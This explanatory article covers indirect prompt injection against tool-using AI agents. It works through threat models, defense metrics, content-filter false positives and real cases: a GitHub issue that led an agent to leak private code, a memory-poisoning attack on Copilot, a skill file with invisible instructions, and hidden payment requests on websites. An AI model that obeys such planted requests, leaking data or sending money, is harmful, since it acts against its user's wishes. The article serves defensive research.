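# Detecting embedded action requests as a defense for tool-using AI agents

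## How tool-using agents come to read other people's instructions

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as email, a browser, a shell or a payment service. Much of the text those tools return comes from people the user has never met, and some of it includes requests to click a link, pay a bill, forward a file or install a package. Any such request is an embedded action request, whatever its tone or its author's intent. Many are routine, but others are attacks, in which someone puts the request where an agent will read it so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

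Defenses fall roughly into two kinds. Some judge how a passage reads and remove whatever seems malicious. Others, called structural defenses, rely on where the text came from or what it can cause the agent to do, so they work the same way however polite the passage is. Which kind deserves more trust depends largely on whether an agent can reliably notice embedded requests, including fluent and harmless-looking ones, which depends on how agents take in text.

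### The agent loop

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, finds tool calls in that text (structured lines that name a tool and its arguments), runs them, and feeds the results back to the model.

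Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that a plumber sent yesterday. The harness gives the model the user's request and the system prompt, in which the developer has described the agent's job and tools. The model writes a call to the mail tool with the plumber's name as the search term. The harness runs the search and appends the email it finds, which is tool output, to everything that came before. The model then processes the whole record, including its own first call, and writes a second call to make a payment, using the amount and account number from the email. The bank's confirmation comes back as more tool output, and the model tells the user that the bill is paid. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes the same cycle with two optional stages, a lookup in a reference database and written reasoning before each call.

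In this example, the agent used a stranger's text to determine where to send the money, as the user wanted. It could not have paid the bill without using information from the email. But the same email might also contain a request for a copy of the user's latest bank statement, and the harness would append that request along with the rest.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. The harness may store the system prompt, the request and the tool outputs as separate messages, but software joins them into one sequence before the model runs. In the example code that OpenAI publishes with its Harmony package, a single function call turns a system message, a developer message and a user message into one list of tokens.

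Special markers in that list record where each message starts and what role it has. Model providers train their models to rank these roles in what is called the instruction hierarchy. Tool outputs rank lowest, so the model should use the information in them but not follow their instructions. However, the model has only learned this ranking, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much role markers affect what happens inside a model. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so that only the markers distinguished the classes. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. With the correct markers, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered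 as its reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% with every marker removed and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user markers, so the probe readings depended on style far more than on the markers. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded far more often where the probes had measured more confusion about roles.

The clearest of these figures come from one conversation and one small model, although Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in others. In their own agent tests, plain injections, which posed as a command from the user, worked 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b but at most 2% of the time on the other models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family. A model might resist because it recognizes that the text came from a web page and so has no authority, or because the text resembles attacks it met in training. Ye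 and colleagues think the second reason explains most of the good scores, because human testers and attacks that adapt to the defense still succeed at very high rates. The difference matters to anyone relying on detection, since a memorized pattern protects only against requests that resemble it, and a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show which reason applies.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

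Willison popularized the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, taking the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A carelessly built website creates a database command by inserting a visitor's input into a template, so a visitor who types part of a command into the form gets the database to run it. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, traces both attacks to joining trusted instructions and untrusted input into one string.

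Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. They send the database a command with placeholders and supply the visitor's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret that input as a command. Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a model only ever predicts the "next token". Training and labeling try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as developers can eliminate SQL injection.

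He prefers another comparison from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what a confused model can do and assume that, at worst, an attacker could do whatever direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

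Another difference is that a name typed into a web form never needs to act as a command, whereas users often want an agent to follow instructions it reads. Wang and colleagues give the examples of an agent that follows a configuration file and one that must check a condition in its surroundings before choosing what to do. Completely separating instructions from data would stop the attacks, but it would also prevent a fair amount of legitimate work. Wang and colleagues found that most benchmarks leave such tasks out, which makes defenses that simply block the content look better than they are.

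David C's argument concerns the inside of the model, so it doesn't rule out a firm boundary elsewhere. Ordinary software around the model can still block a payment, however convincing the text that led to it.

### Indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no direct access to the model plants text in data that the model is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's GPT-4-powered Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and test applications they had built.

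Their list of delivery routes still covers most cases. An attacker can publish a web page for a search to find, put text into a code repository, or send an email. They can hide the text from human readers on a page or put it inside an image. They can also get a user to copy a passage and paste it into the chat. The possible harms include data theft, fraud, and messages that spread themselves between email assistants. The paper's worked demonstrations showed that these attacks were possible, but not how often they succeed. Willison has since listed data-leaking attacks on more than a dozen products.

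People confuse indirect prompt injection with jailbreaking so often that Willison (2024) titled a post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to break its provider's rules, for instance by producing dangerous instructions, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user is the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likens the attack to phishing, with a third party misleading the model instead of a person.

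Jailbreaks and embedded action requests call for different defenses. A jailbreak usually aims at content that is harmful in itself, so a safety filter has something to detect. An embedded request may be for something agents do routinely, such as forwarding an email. That action is an attack only when the user did not ask for it.

### The threat model

A threat model sets out whom a defender trusts and what an attacker can do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) clearly states the usual one. The defender trusts the user, the model, the software that runs the tool calls, and any defense the operator has installed, but not the content that tools return. A hotel review or an email may come from an attacker, and the agent cannot tell from the text alone whether it does.

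Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who can write to at least one place that the agent will read, but who has no access to the model's internals and does not know what the user will ask. The attacker wants either a tool call that the user never wanted or a legitimate call with altered details, such as the right payment to the wrong account. The second is harder to spot because the action itself matches the request. Ma and colleagues also let the attacker try many versions and see which ones succeed, which is realistic when the attacker can confirm success by checking whether money has arrived in an account.

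Real systems can mix trusted and untrusted text. When a user pastes in a stranger's text, it arrives through the trusted channel. An agent with long-term memory may save a planted request and read it again weeks later among its own notes. Wang and colleagues classify reference databases and training data as partly trusted for similar reasons, although most of the studies they surveyed treat both as safe.

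### Where a defense can act

A defense can step in at five points between the arrival of a stranger's text and its effect on the world.

- **The content.** A content filter removes text that it judges malicious before the agent reads it, while an instruction detector looks for any instruction in the data, malicious or not.
- **The prompt.** Spotlighting marks or transforms untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions.
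- **The model.** Training on an instruction hierarchy teaches the model to give tool outputs the least authority.
- **The system's design.** In a dual-LLM design, one model plans the actions without seeing any untrusted text, and another reads that text without access to tools.
- **The proposed action.** A check compares each tool call with the user's request or with a fixed policy, or asks the user to confirm it, before the harness runs it.

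Filtering depends entirely on how text reads. Dual-LLM designs and action checks based on a fixed policy are structural. Spotlighting and instruction-hierarchy training fall in between, because they use information about where text came from but rely on the model to act on it. Researchers categorize these defenses in different ways. Wang and colleagues sort 41 published defenses into 18 that work on text, 7 that work on the model and 16 that work on execution, whereas Ma and colleagues count the instruction hierarchy as a prompt-level defense. Companies combine several kinds of defense. OpenAI, for example, lists training, monitoring, sandboxing and user confirmations among its layers.

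### Measuring a defense

Suppose a developer runs an email agent 100 times with a content filter on. In 50 runs the mailbox holds only ordinary mail. The agent finishes the user's task in 40 of them, and 5 of the 10 failures happen because the filter blocked a harmless message. In the other 50 runs the mailbox contains a planted request. The agent carries out the attacker's goal in 10, completes only the user's task in 30, and does neither in the last 10.

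| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean utility | User tasks completed when no attack is present | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| Attack success rate | Attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal | 10 of 50, or 20% |
| Utility under attack | Attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects | 30 of 50, or 60% |
| False positive rate | Clean runs in which the defense flags harmless content | 5 of 50, or 10% |

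The first three definitions follow *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark in which clean utility is called "benign utility". Utility under attack is worth reporting separately because of the 10 attacked runs in which nothing useful happened. An attacker who cannot control an agent may still be able to stop it working.

False positives seem like less of a problem in a test like this than they would be in use, because half of the mailboxes contained an attack. If one email in 1,000 contained an attack, a filter that wrongly flagged a tenth of harmless emails would raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

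*CT0* (2026), a paper on models for cybersecurity work, shows that judging a guard only by how many attacks it stops can be misleading. An agent running the paper's S2 model with no guard completed 23 of 32 clean tasks and carried out the attacker's goal in 16 of 64 attacked runs. With the S1 model as a guard, successful attacks fell to 4, but completed clean tasks fell to 13. With S2 as the guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 clean tasks. A simple pattern-matching guard stopped every attack, but the agent then finished only 18 of the 64 user tasks under attack, compared with 42 with no guard. The samples are small and the test used two fixed attacks, so the pattern-matching guard's perfect score is little evidence that it would stop reworded ones.

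*Kairos* (2026) combines two of the measures into one score by multiplying clean utility by one minus the attack success rate. On the *CT0* results, this score is 0.54 for the S2 agent with no guard, 0.38 with the S1 guard and 0.67 with the S2 guard. The S1 guard therefore scores lower than no guard, but whether it is worse in practice depends on what the agent can do. If the agent can empty a bank account, one hijacked run may do more harm than many unfinished tasks.

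The attack success rate also depends on what counts as success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) separates strict success, in which the agent completes the attacker's goal with the required details, from relaxed success, which includes attempts. An agent that tries to pay the attacker but gets the account number wrong counts as compromised only under the relaxed definition. The strict definition can therefore make an agent look safe when it is merely incompetent. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often fell for the injection but then failed at the attacker's task.

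A low rate of successful attacks is less reassuring than a low rate of accidental errors. Willison calls 99% protection a failing grade in application security, because attackers keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Actual attempts are not independent. An attacker who resends the same blocked text may gain nothing, while one who learns from each failure can do considerably better than 63%.

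## Deciding which requests in retrieved content are unauthorized

Measuring a defense requires deciding which requests count as attacks, and the wording of a request is often not enough to tell. Suppose a plumber emails a $180 invoice that ends "please pay the balance to the account below." With the same email, the user might tell an agent to summarize it, to pay the invoice, or to carry out any requests in it. Paying would be a serious mistake if the user wanted a summary, and so would refusing to pay if the user wanted the bill settled.

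### Three questions about one email

A defense can check whether a passage looks malicious, whether it requests an action, and whether the user authorized that action. Content filters check for malice, and instruction detectors check for requests. Checking authorization also requires knowing what the user asked for.

| The user's request | Does the email look malicious? | Does it ask for an action? | Did the user authorize the payment? |
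|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarize this email" | No | Yes | No |
| "Pay this invoice" | No | Yes | Yes, but the email supplies the amount and the account |
| "Do whatever this email asks" | No | Yes | Yes, and perhaps other things the email asks for |

Whether the email is malicious and whether it requests an action depend only on the email, so the answers are the same in all three cases. A defense that reads only the email must therefore treat the cases alike. Removing the request prevents the agent from paying the invoice, but letting it through fails to protect the user who wanted a summary. Better training data would not help, since the missing information is in the user's request. A detector can still be useful if it passes what it finds to another component that has the user's request and can compare the two.

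*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a document asks its reader to send a finished report to a certain address. That request is a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but it is only text to summarize if the user wants a summary.

The three questions can have different answers in other cases too. A security article may quote dozens of attack phrases without making any request of its reader. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes many real injections and opens with a request that AI agents treat the page as educational and not follow the commands in it. This is itself an embedded action request, but most users would be glad for their agent to comply. A forged invoice might state only an amount and an account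 number. It contains no request and looks like any other bill, but an agent told to pay it will send money to the forger.

### How much the user leaves open

Ma and colleagues sort user tasks by how much of the agent's behavior the user leaves to outside content.

In a fully specified task, the user names the action and all of its details. For example, the user might ask the agent to change an address and type out the new one in full. "Summarize this email" is also fully specified, because the user has named the only thing the agent needs to do. Any payment during this task is unauthorized, and a simple program could establish that without reading the email.

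In a param-open task ("param" is short for parameter), the user names the action, but the agent must read at least one detail from the content. For example, a user who receives a plumber's invoice by email might tell the agent, "Pay this invoice." The user has authorized a payment to the plumber, but not necessarily to whatever account the email lists. If a forger has changed the account number, the agent can't detect this from the user's request. It would need to check another source, such as a record of an earlier payment to the plumber, or ask the user.

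In an action-open task, the user asks the agent to take whatever actions the content specifies, as in "Do whatever this email asks." Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who tells the agent to complete every task on a to-do list at some web address. An attacker who can edit that list only has to add an item. The item can read like ordinary data, so a filter that looks for instruction-like text may well miss it. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed considerably more often on action-open tasks.

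Even an action-open request has limits. Few people who say "do whatever the plumber's email asks" would want the agent to send the plumber their bank statements. Chang and colleagues hold that the user's task and the system's policies always bound any authority the user delegates. That seems right, but the user hasn't stated those bounds, so the agent has to infer them. Inferring them more broadly lets the agent do more legitimate work but makes it easier to exploit. This problem isn't rare, because people typically leave details to an agent instead of spelling out every step, as Ma and colleagues observe.

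### Nine ways in which injections differ

Chang and colleagues offer a detailed scheme for describing these differences. Earlier schemes mostly classified the attacker's text, but theirs also classifies the user's task and the system around the agent, including its tools, memory and rules about which sources to trust. They kept a dimension only if the other dimensions could not fully express it and if changing it would affect what a defense must observe, where it must act or what it must assume.

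| Dimension | The two categories | What one must know besides the injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted source | The system's trust policy |
| Fragmentation | One piece of text or several that work together | The attacker's other pieces of text |
| Presentation visibility | Visible to the user or hidden | What the user's screen displays |
| Instruction interpretability | Readable as it stands, or only after decoding or translation | The reviewer's languages and technical background |
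| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | Nothing |
| Agent state modification | Leaves the agent's memory and settings alone, or changes them | What the system keeps between tasks |
| Topic relation | Off-topic or on-topic | The user's task |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes, or only their details or the answer | The user's task and the available tools |
| Original-task completion | Disrupts the user's task or preserves it | The user's task |

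Fragmentation, interpretability and conditionality depend mainly on what the attacker wrote. Judging the other six requires knowledge of the user's task or the system, so even a very capable classifier can't do this from a single passage.

The source label records whether the system treats a passage's source as trusted. Chang and colleagues describe an email agent that treats mail from outside the organization as untrusted and mail from colleagues as trusted, so the same malicious sentence gets a different label depending on who sent it. The label reflects policy and doesn't guarantee that the content is safe. If a company trusted its regular suppliers, an invoice sent by a criminal who had broken into a supplier's email account would still be labeled trusted.

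A conditional injection takes effect only in certain circumstances. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction to forward the document to a stranger only if the user asks to pay it. If the user asks for a summary instead, nothing happens. A reader can see the condition in the text, but a defense that tests the invoice by running the agent on a different task and checking for harmful actions may miss the injection.

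Topic relation is whether the injection is about the same subject as the user's task. If the user asks for a summary of an invoice, an injected instruction to replace the summary with an advertisement is off-topic, while an instruction to report a lower total is on-topic and harder to separate from the information the user wanted.

Some injections are meant to change which actions the agent takes, while others are meant to change only the details of an action or the wording of an answer. If the user asks for a summary of an invoice and an injection makes the agent pay it, the injection has added an action. If the injection instead makes the agent report a total of $50 when the invoice shows $500, the agent has taken only the expected action, but the summary is wrong. A check on which tools the agent uses could catch the payment but not the false total.

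Which of these categories a text falls into can depend on the user's task. For example, the forged invoice might include the usual request to pay. A payment would be an extra action if the user wants a summary, but if the user wants to pay the bill, the payment is expected and only the account is wrong.

Chang and colleagues tested whether such differences affect results. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo's office suite and had a model rewrite each one so that the injection was conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model tested without an added defense, resisted all 40 original attacks, but 7 of the 40 rewritten ones (17.5%) succeeded. A model that resists every attack in one set can therefore still be vulnerable to others. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because all three properties changed together and the rewriting could also alter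 the user's task.

Some of the categories require judgment. When Chang and colleagues had four OpenAI models label 1,049 cases, the models disagreed mostly on questions of meaning, such as whether an injection was on-topic. This is hard to judge partly because a topic can be defined broadly or narrowly. Chang and colleagues treated booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, although both are parts of planning a trip, and they suggest that each application define its own boundaries. A developer who wants to block off-topic requests will also have to decide what counts as on-topic.

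### Three attacks that resembled ordinary work

Chang and colleagues apply their scheme to six attacks that researchers demonstrated against real products. In one, an attacker posted a problem report in a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The attacker made the report look ordinary, but when a user asked a coding agent to deal with it, its text led the agent to collect information from the user's private projects and publish it in a proposed change to the public one.

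This attack was on-topic, because it used the same GitHub workflow the user had authorized and left the requested repair intact. Checking the report for instructions would not have helped much, since every problem report contains a request for work. Checking whether the user authorized an action is a better test, though some steps are still hard to judge. A repair might require the agent to read a private project, but publishing its contents is much harder to justify as part of fixing a public problem.

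An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, started with a document about Albert Einstein that contained planted text. Copilot wrote the summary the user wanted, then followed the planted text and asked whether the information had been helpful. Any answer, positive or negative, triggered Copilot to save a malicious instruction in its long-term memory. That instruction influenced later conversations, including responses that contained the user's secrets.

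The Copilot case is a problem for some structural defenses as well as for filters. A defense may correctly limit what the Einstein document can cause during the first conversation but not what the saved instruction can cause later, when the agent retrieves it as its own memory. Chang and colleagues conclude that a system with long-term memory also needs controls on what the agent can save and how it reuses saved content.

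In another case, the user trusted the source from the start. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, so it is expected to contain instructions. The attacker took a genuine skill about security practices and added instructions in invisible characters, which directed Anthropic's Claude to run a command of the attacker's choosing. The user had knowingly installed the skill but had approved only the text they could see.

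### From commands to persuasion

Early injections often simply ordered the model to do something. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the social engineering that con artists use on people.

OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. Disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring, it listed several plausible office chores, including finding an employee's name and address. The email claimed that the reader's AI assistant was fully authorized to process such records and contained instructions for the assistant to submit them to an outside address, described as a compliance system. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing against ChatGPT.

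The user's request probably helped the attacker. The user had asked ChatGPT for in-depth research on the day's emails and told it to check every source that could supply information about a process for new employees. This is close to an action-open task because the choice of sources depended on the emails, and the attacker offered one in an email.

The agent should have ignored the email's claim of authorization, because a stranger can't give an agent permission to share an employer's records, no matter how official the message sounds. But an agent can't tell from the message alone whether the sender has that authority, which is why OpenAI compares detecting such emails to detecting lies, often without the necessary context.

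The 50% figure applies to one email and one user request, and OpenAI gives neither the model version nor the number of attempts. The company also reports that most attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses. The example shows that a well-written request could work about half the time under favorable conditions, but 50% is not an average success rate.

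### Payment requests on live websites

In July 2026, news reports described websites with hidden payment requests aimed at AI agents. The main source was *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler, whose researchers had found a site that posed as documentation for a Python library. The site used text invisible to human visitors to tell agents that they needed a $3 developer license to fix an error, and it offered payment by card or cryptocurrency. A buyer who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake access key. The visible page offered the same license to human programmers.

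A request like this may not look malicious, because software companies sell licenses and agents may need to buy them. The purchase is authorized only if the user gave the agent permission to spend money on the task. Even with that permission, the agent would need a way to find out that the license was worthless.

Zscaler built a test agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 language models. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used no real money, and the researchers set no spending limits so they could measure the greatest possible exposure. A real deployment with a limit or a confirmation step might have stopped some of the payments, although a limit would have to be very low to block a $3 purchase. Zscaler's research director, Amit Banker, told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen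 small amounts for that reason.

There is no evidence that a real agent ever paid. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but only in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests that those payments may have come from earlier attacks. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless states that the attacks caused unauthorized payments and financial losses. Zscaler's report supports only the conclusion that someone published the requests and that some models complied with them in a laboratory.

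A second site in the same report imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official site. When Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Reliable information from outside the suspicious page protected the models.

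Other companies had already found payment requests. In March 2026, Unit 42 described pages that tried to make agents buy a subscription, donate money, order running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. It also described a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 attempts to persuade an automated reviewer to approve it. The researchers knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a reviewer in actual use. The following month, Sewani listed ten pages, including one with another donation request, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post for the security company Forcepoint.

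These reports overlap, so their examples can't be added together. The $5,000 request appears in both Unit 42's article and Sewani's, and the running-shoe site appears in both Unit 42's article and Zscaler's. The motives behind the requests are also uncertain. Sewani takes the exact amount and step-by-step directions in the $5,000 request as signs of a serious attack, but a prankster could have written the same thing.

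### How common injections are on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) provides the best available estimate of how common injections are on the web. The three researchers and a fourth colleague searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches and then checked them, partly by hand, to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses.

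Only 12,075 of the matches, or 43%, were real instructions to AI systems. They appeared on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million addresses searched, and those pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million sites. Google had the same problem with its scan of Common Crawl, published in April 2026. Most matches from a simple search were harmless, and many came from people writing about prompt injection. A filter that relies on such phrases would block much security research.

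Many of the real instructions were not attempts to steal anything. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two other search services, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. They then sorted the injections by purpose, assigning some of them more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
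| Identifying AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, person or website | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

None of these categories concerns payments. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed about four-fifths of the injections on their own sites, so most don't fit the usual picture of a criminal planting text on someone else's page. Google also found pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI systems away, along with a small number of unsophisticated attempts to steal data or delete files. Some site owners asked AI systems to include useful context in their summaries, and Google considered these requests benign.

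A request can be unauthorized without being malicious. A website owner may have a good reason to ask an AI visitor to identify itself, for example on a form meant for human applicants, but the user who sent the agent may not have agreed to that or want it. A defense that enforces only the user's wishes would ignore the request. This protects the user but leaves open whether the owner was entitled to an honest answer.

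About 99% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found tried to replace the model's task outright. This is compatible with OpenAI's account of a shift toward persuasion, because OpenAI was describing the most effective attacks, while Khodayari and colleagues counted all the injections they could find on the web with a list of mostly blunt phrases. An email as polite as OpenAI's example would probably not have matched. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss implied requests, disguised text and languages other than English, and they present their count as a lower bound. Unit 42 reports that most of the prompts it saw used social engineering, but it counts crude claims of special authority, such as a supposed "developer mode," as social engineering.

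Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the injections. They asked 13 models to summarize 100 pages containing injections, each in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials when they received the page as plain text and in 1.1% when they received its HTML code, which can reveal that text is hidden. Part of this difference arose because some models failed to handle the long HTML inputs. The smaller open models were the most vulnerable, following 8% of injections in plain text. In six trials, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and then followed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the results don't show how often an agent would take a harmful action.

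Google detected 32% more malicious injections in its scans in February 2026 than in November 2025, which suggests that the problem is growing. Google published no totals, so the increase could be a large number of new attacks or only a handful.

The rate of 8 pages per million also doesn't measure an agent's chance of meeting an injection, because agents don't visit pages at random. The people behind the fake Python library had filled their site with search terms so that it would appear when someone looked for help with that software. Common Crawl leaves out private email and pages that require a login, including most social media, so the counts don't show how often an agent will find a false invoice in an inbox.

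## Filtering content that looks malicious

Developers can put a content filter in front of an agent to block malicious-looking text without changing the agent or its model. Some filters are small classifiers that score a passage. Others are language models that return the text with the suspicious parts removed.

### How a classifier becomes a filter

Most of the small classifiers are built on an encoder, a language model that turns a passage into a list of numbers rather than generating text. Developers add a final layer that converts those numbers into a probability of attack, then train the whole model on examples labeled harmless or malicious.

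Few developers publish their training data, but Li and Liu (2024) did so in *InjecGuard*. They combined 20 public datasets into a collection of 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. Because public data contained few attacks in formats such as CSV files, they had GPT-4o-mini write 435 of the examples in 17 formats, including emails, web pages and log files. They trained DeBERTaV3-base, a Microsoft encoder, for three passes over the whole collection. The filter is now better known as *PIGuard*, the name it received in Li, Liu and colleagues (2025).

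The result is a score between 0 and 1. In the examples on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page, a greeting scores 0.001, and a message telling the model to drop its instructions and explain something unsafe scores 1.000. The developer chooses a threshold, and software treats any text that scores above it as an attack. The software can then discard the whole tool output, cut the flagged passage, or stop and ask the user.

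Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, and labels text benign or malicious. The first version also had a separate label for injections, which Meta dropped for simplicity. According to *Prompt Guard 2*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, the newer version focuses on explicit attacks, so a politely worded request to forward a file is not really its target. Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, reports that the larger model detects 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one 88.7% when each wrongly flags 1% of harmless text, compared with 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard. The card attributes the improvement to a change in training that gives the highest scores to text resembling known attacks.

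Prompt Guard 2 can scan only 512 tokens at a time, which is less than about a page of English. Meta recommends splitting longer text and scanning the pieces in parallel. Each piece can trigger a false alarm, so if errors were independent, a 1% false positive rate per piece would become about 10% for a web page split into ten pieces. The filter would also scan an attack that crosses a boundary as two separate parts.

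The security company Protect AI offers a similar filter, also built on DeBERTa. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports that the filter was 99.93% accurate on the company's evaluation data and 95.25% accurate on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used for training. On those 20,000 prompts, the filter detected 99.74% of attacks, and 91.59% of its alarms were correct.

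### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common attacks are, so it can't be carried over from a test set to an inbox. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 tool outputs, of which 10 contain attacks, and its filter detects 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless outputs. The filter will catch 9 or 10 of the attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about one alarm in twelve will be real, even though the filter classifies 99% of the outputs correctly.

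In general, if *r* is the share of outputs that contain attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

When attacks are rare, the false positive rate *f* matters much more than the detection rate *d*. In the example, perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while halving *f* would raise it to 16%.

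Together, the Protect AI figures imply that about half of the 20,000 test prompts were attacks and that the filter flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. If only one output in 1,000 were an attack, a filter with the same error rates would raise about 930 false alarms for every 10 attacks it caught, and the share of correct alarms would drop from 92% to about 1%.

A false alarm can stop an agent from completing the user's task. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on the AgentDojo benchmark. Adding the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 to an agent running GPT-4o reduced clean utility from 81.4% to 71.1%.

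### Words that set filters off

Some harmless texts are much more likely than others to trigger a false alarm. In an example from Li and Liu, a programmer asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code. Protect AI's filter labeled the question an injection, and its attention weights were concentrated almost entirely on the word "ignore."

To measure this problem, which they call over-defense, Li and Liu looked for words that rank much higher in attacks than in ordinary text. They kept 113 after GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers checked the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the words, for a test called NotInject. Protect AI's filter passed 57% of the sentences, and Meta's first Prompt Guard passed fewer than 1%.

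PIGuard's developers tried to reduce their filter's bias against harmless text. After training the filter once, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the filter flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the filter from scratch. The share of harmless NotInject sentences it let through rose from 64% to 87%, and the share of attacks it detected rose from 76% to 77%. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, scored 87% and 79% but took about 8 seconds per text, while PIGuard took 15 milliseconds.

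PIGuard reduced false positives caused by trigger words but did little to reduce them in general. It still flagged 14% of ordinary harmless texts, the same share as Protect AI's filter, and missed 23% of attacks.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested more directly whether the words cause the false alarms. They ran five filters on a set of ordinary harmless prompts, on 113 harmless prompts with three trigger words each, and on the same 113 prompts with those words removed.

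| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged after removing the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison because the ordinary prompts differ from the others in more than vocabulary. Removing the words eliminated most of Prompt Guard 2's false alarms and more than half of Protect AI's. It made almost no difference to Deepset's filter, which rejected nearly everything anyway. Lakera's rate of 58.5% on the 113 hardest NotInject sentences is puzzling because it implies about 66 false alarms, while Li and Liu had found that Lakera's commercial service flagged only 42 of all 339 sentences. The service may have changed between the two tests.

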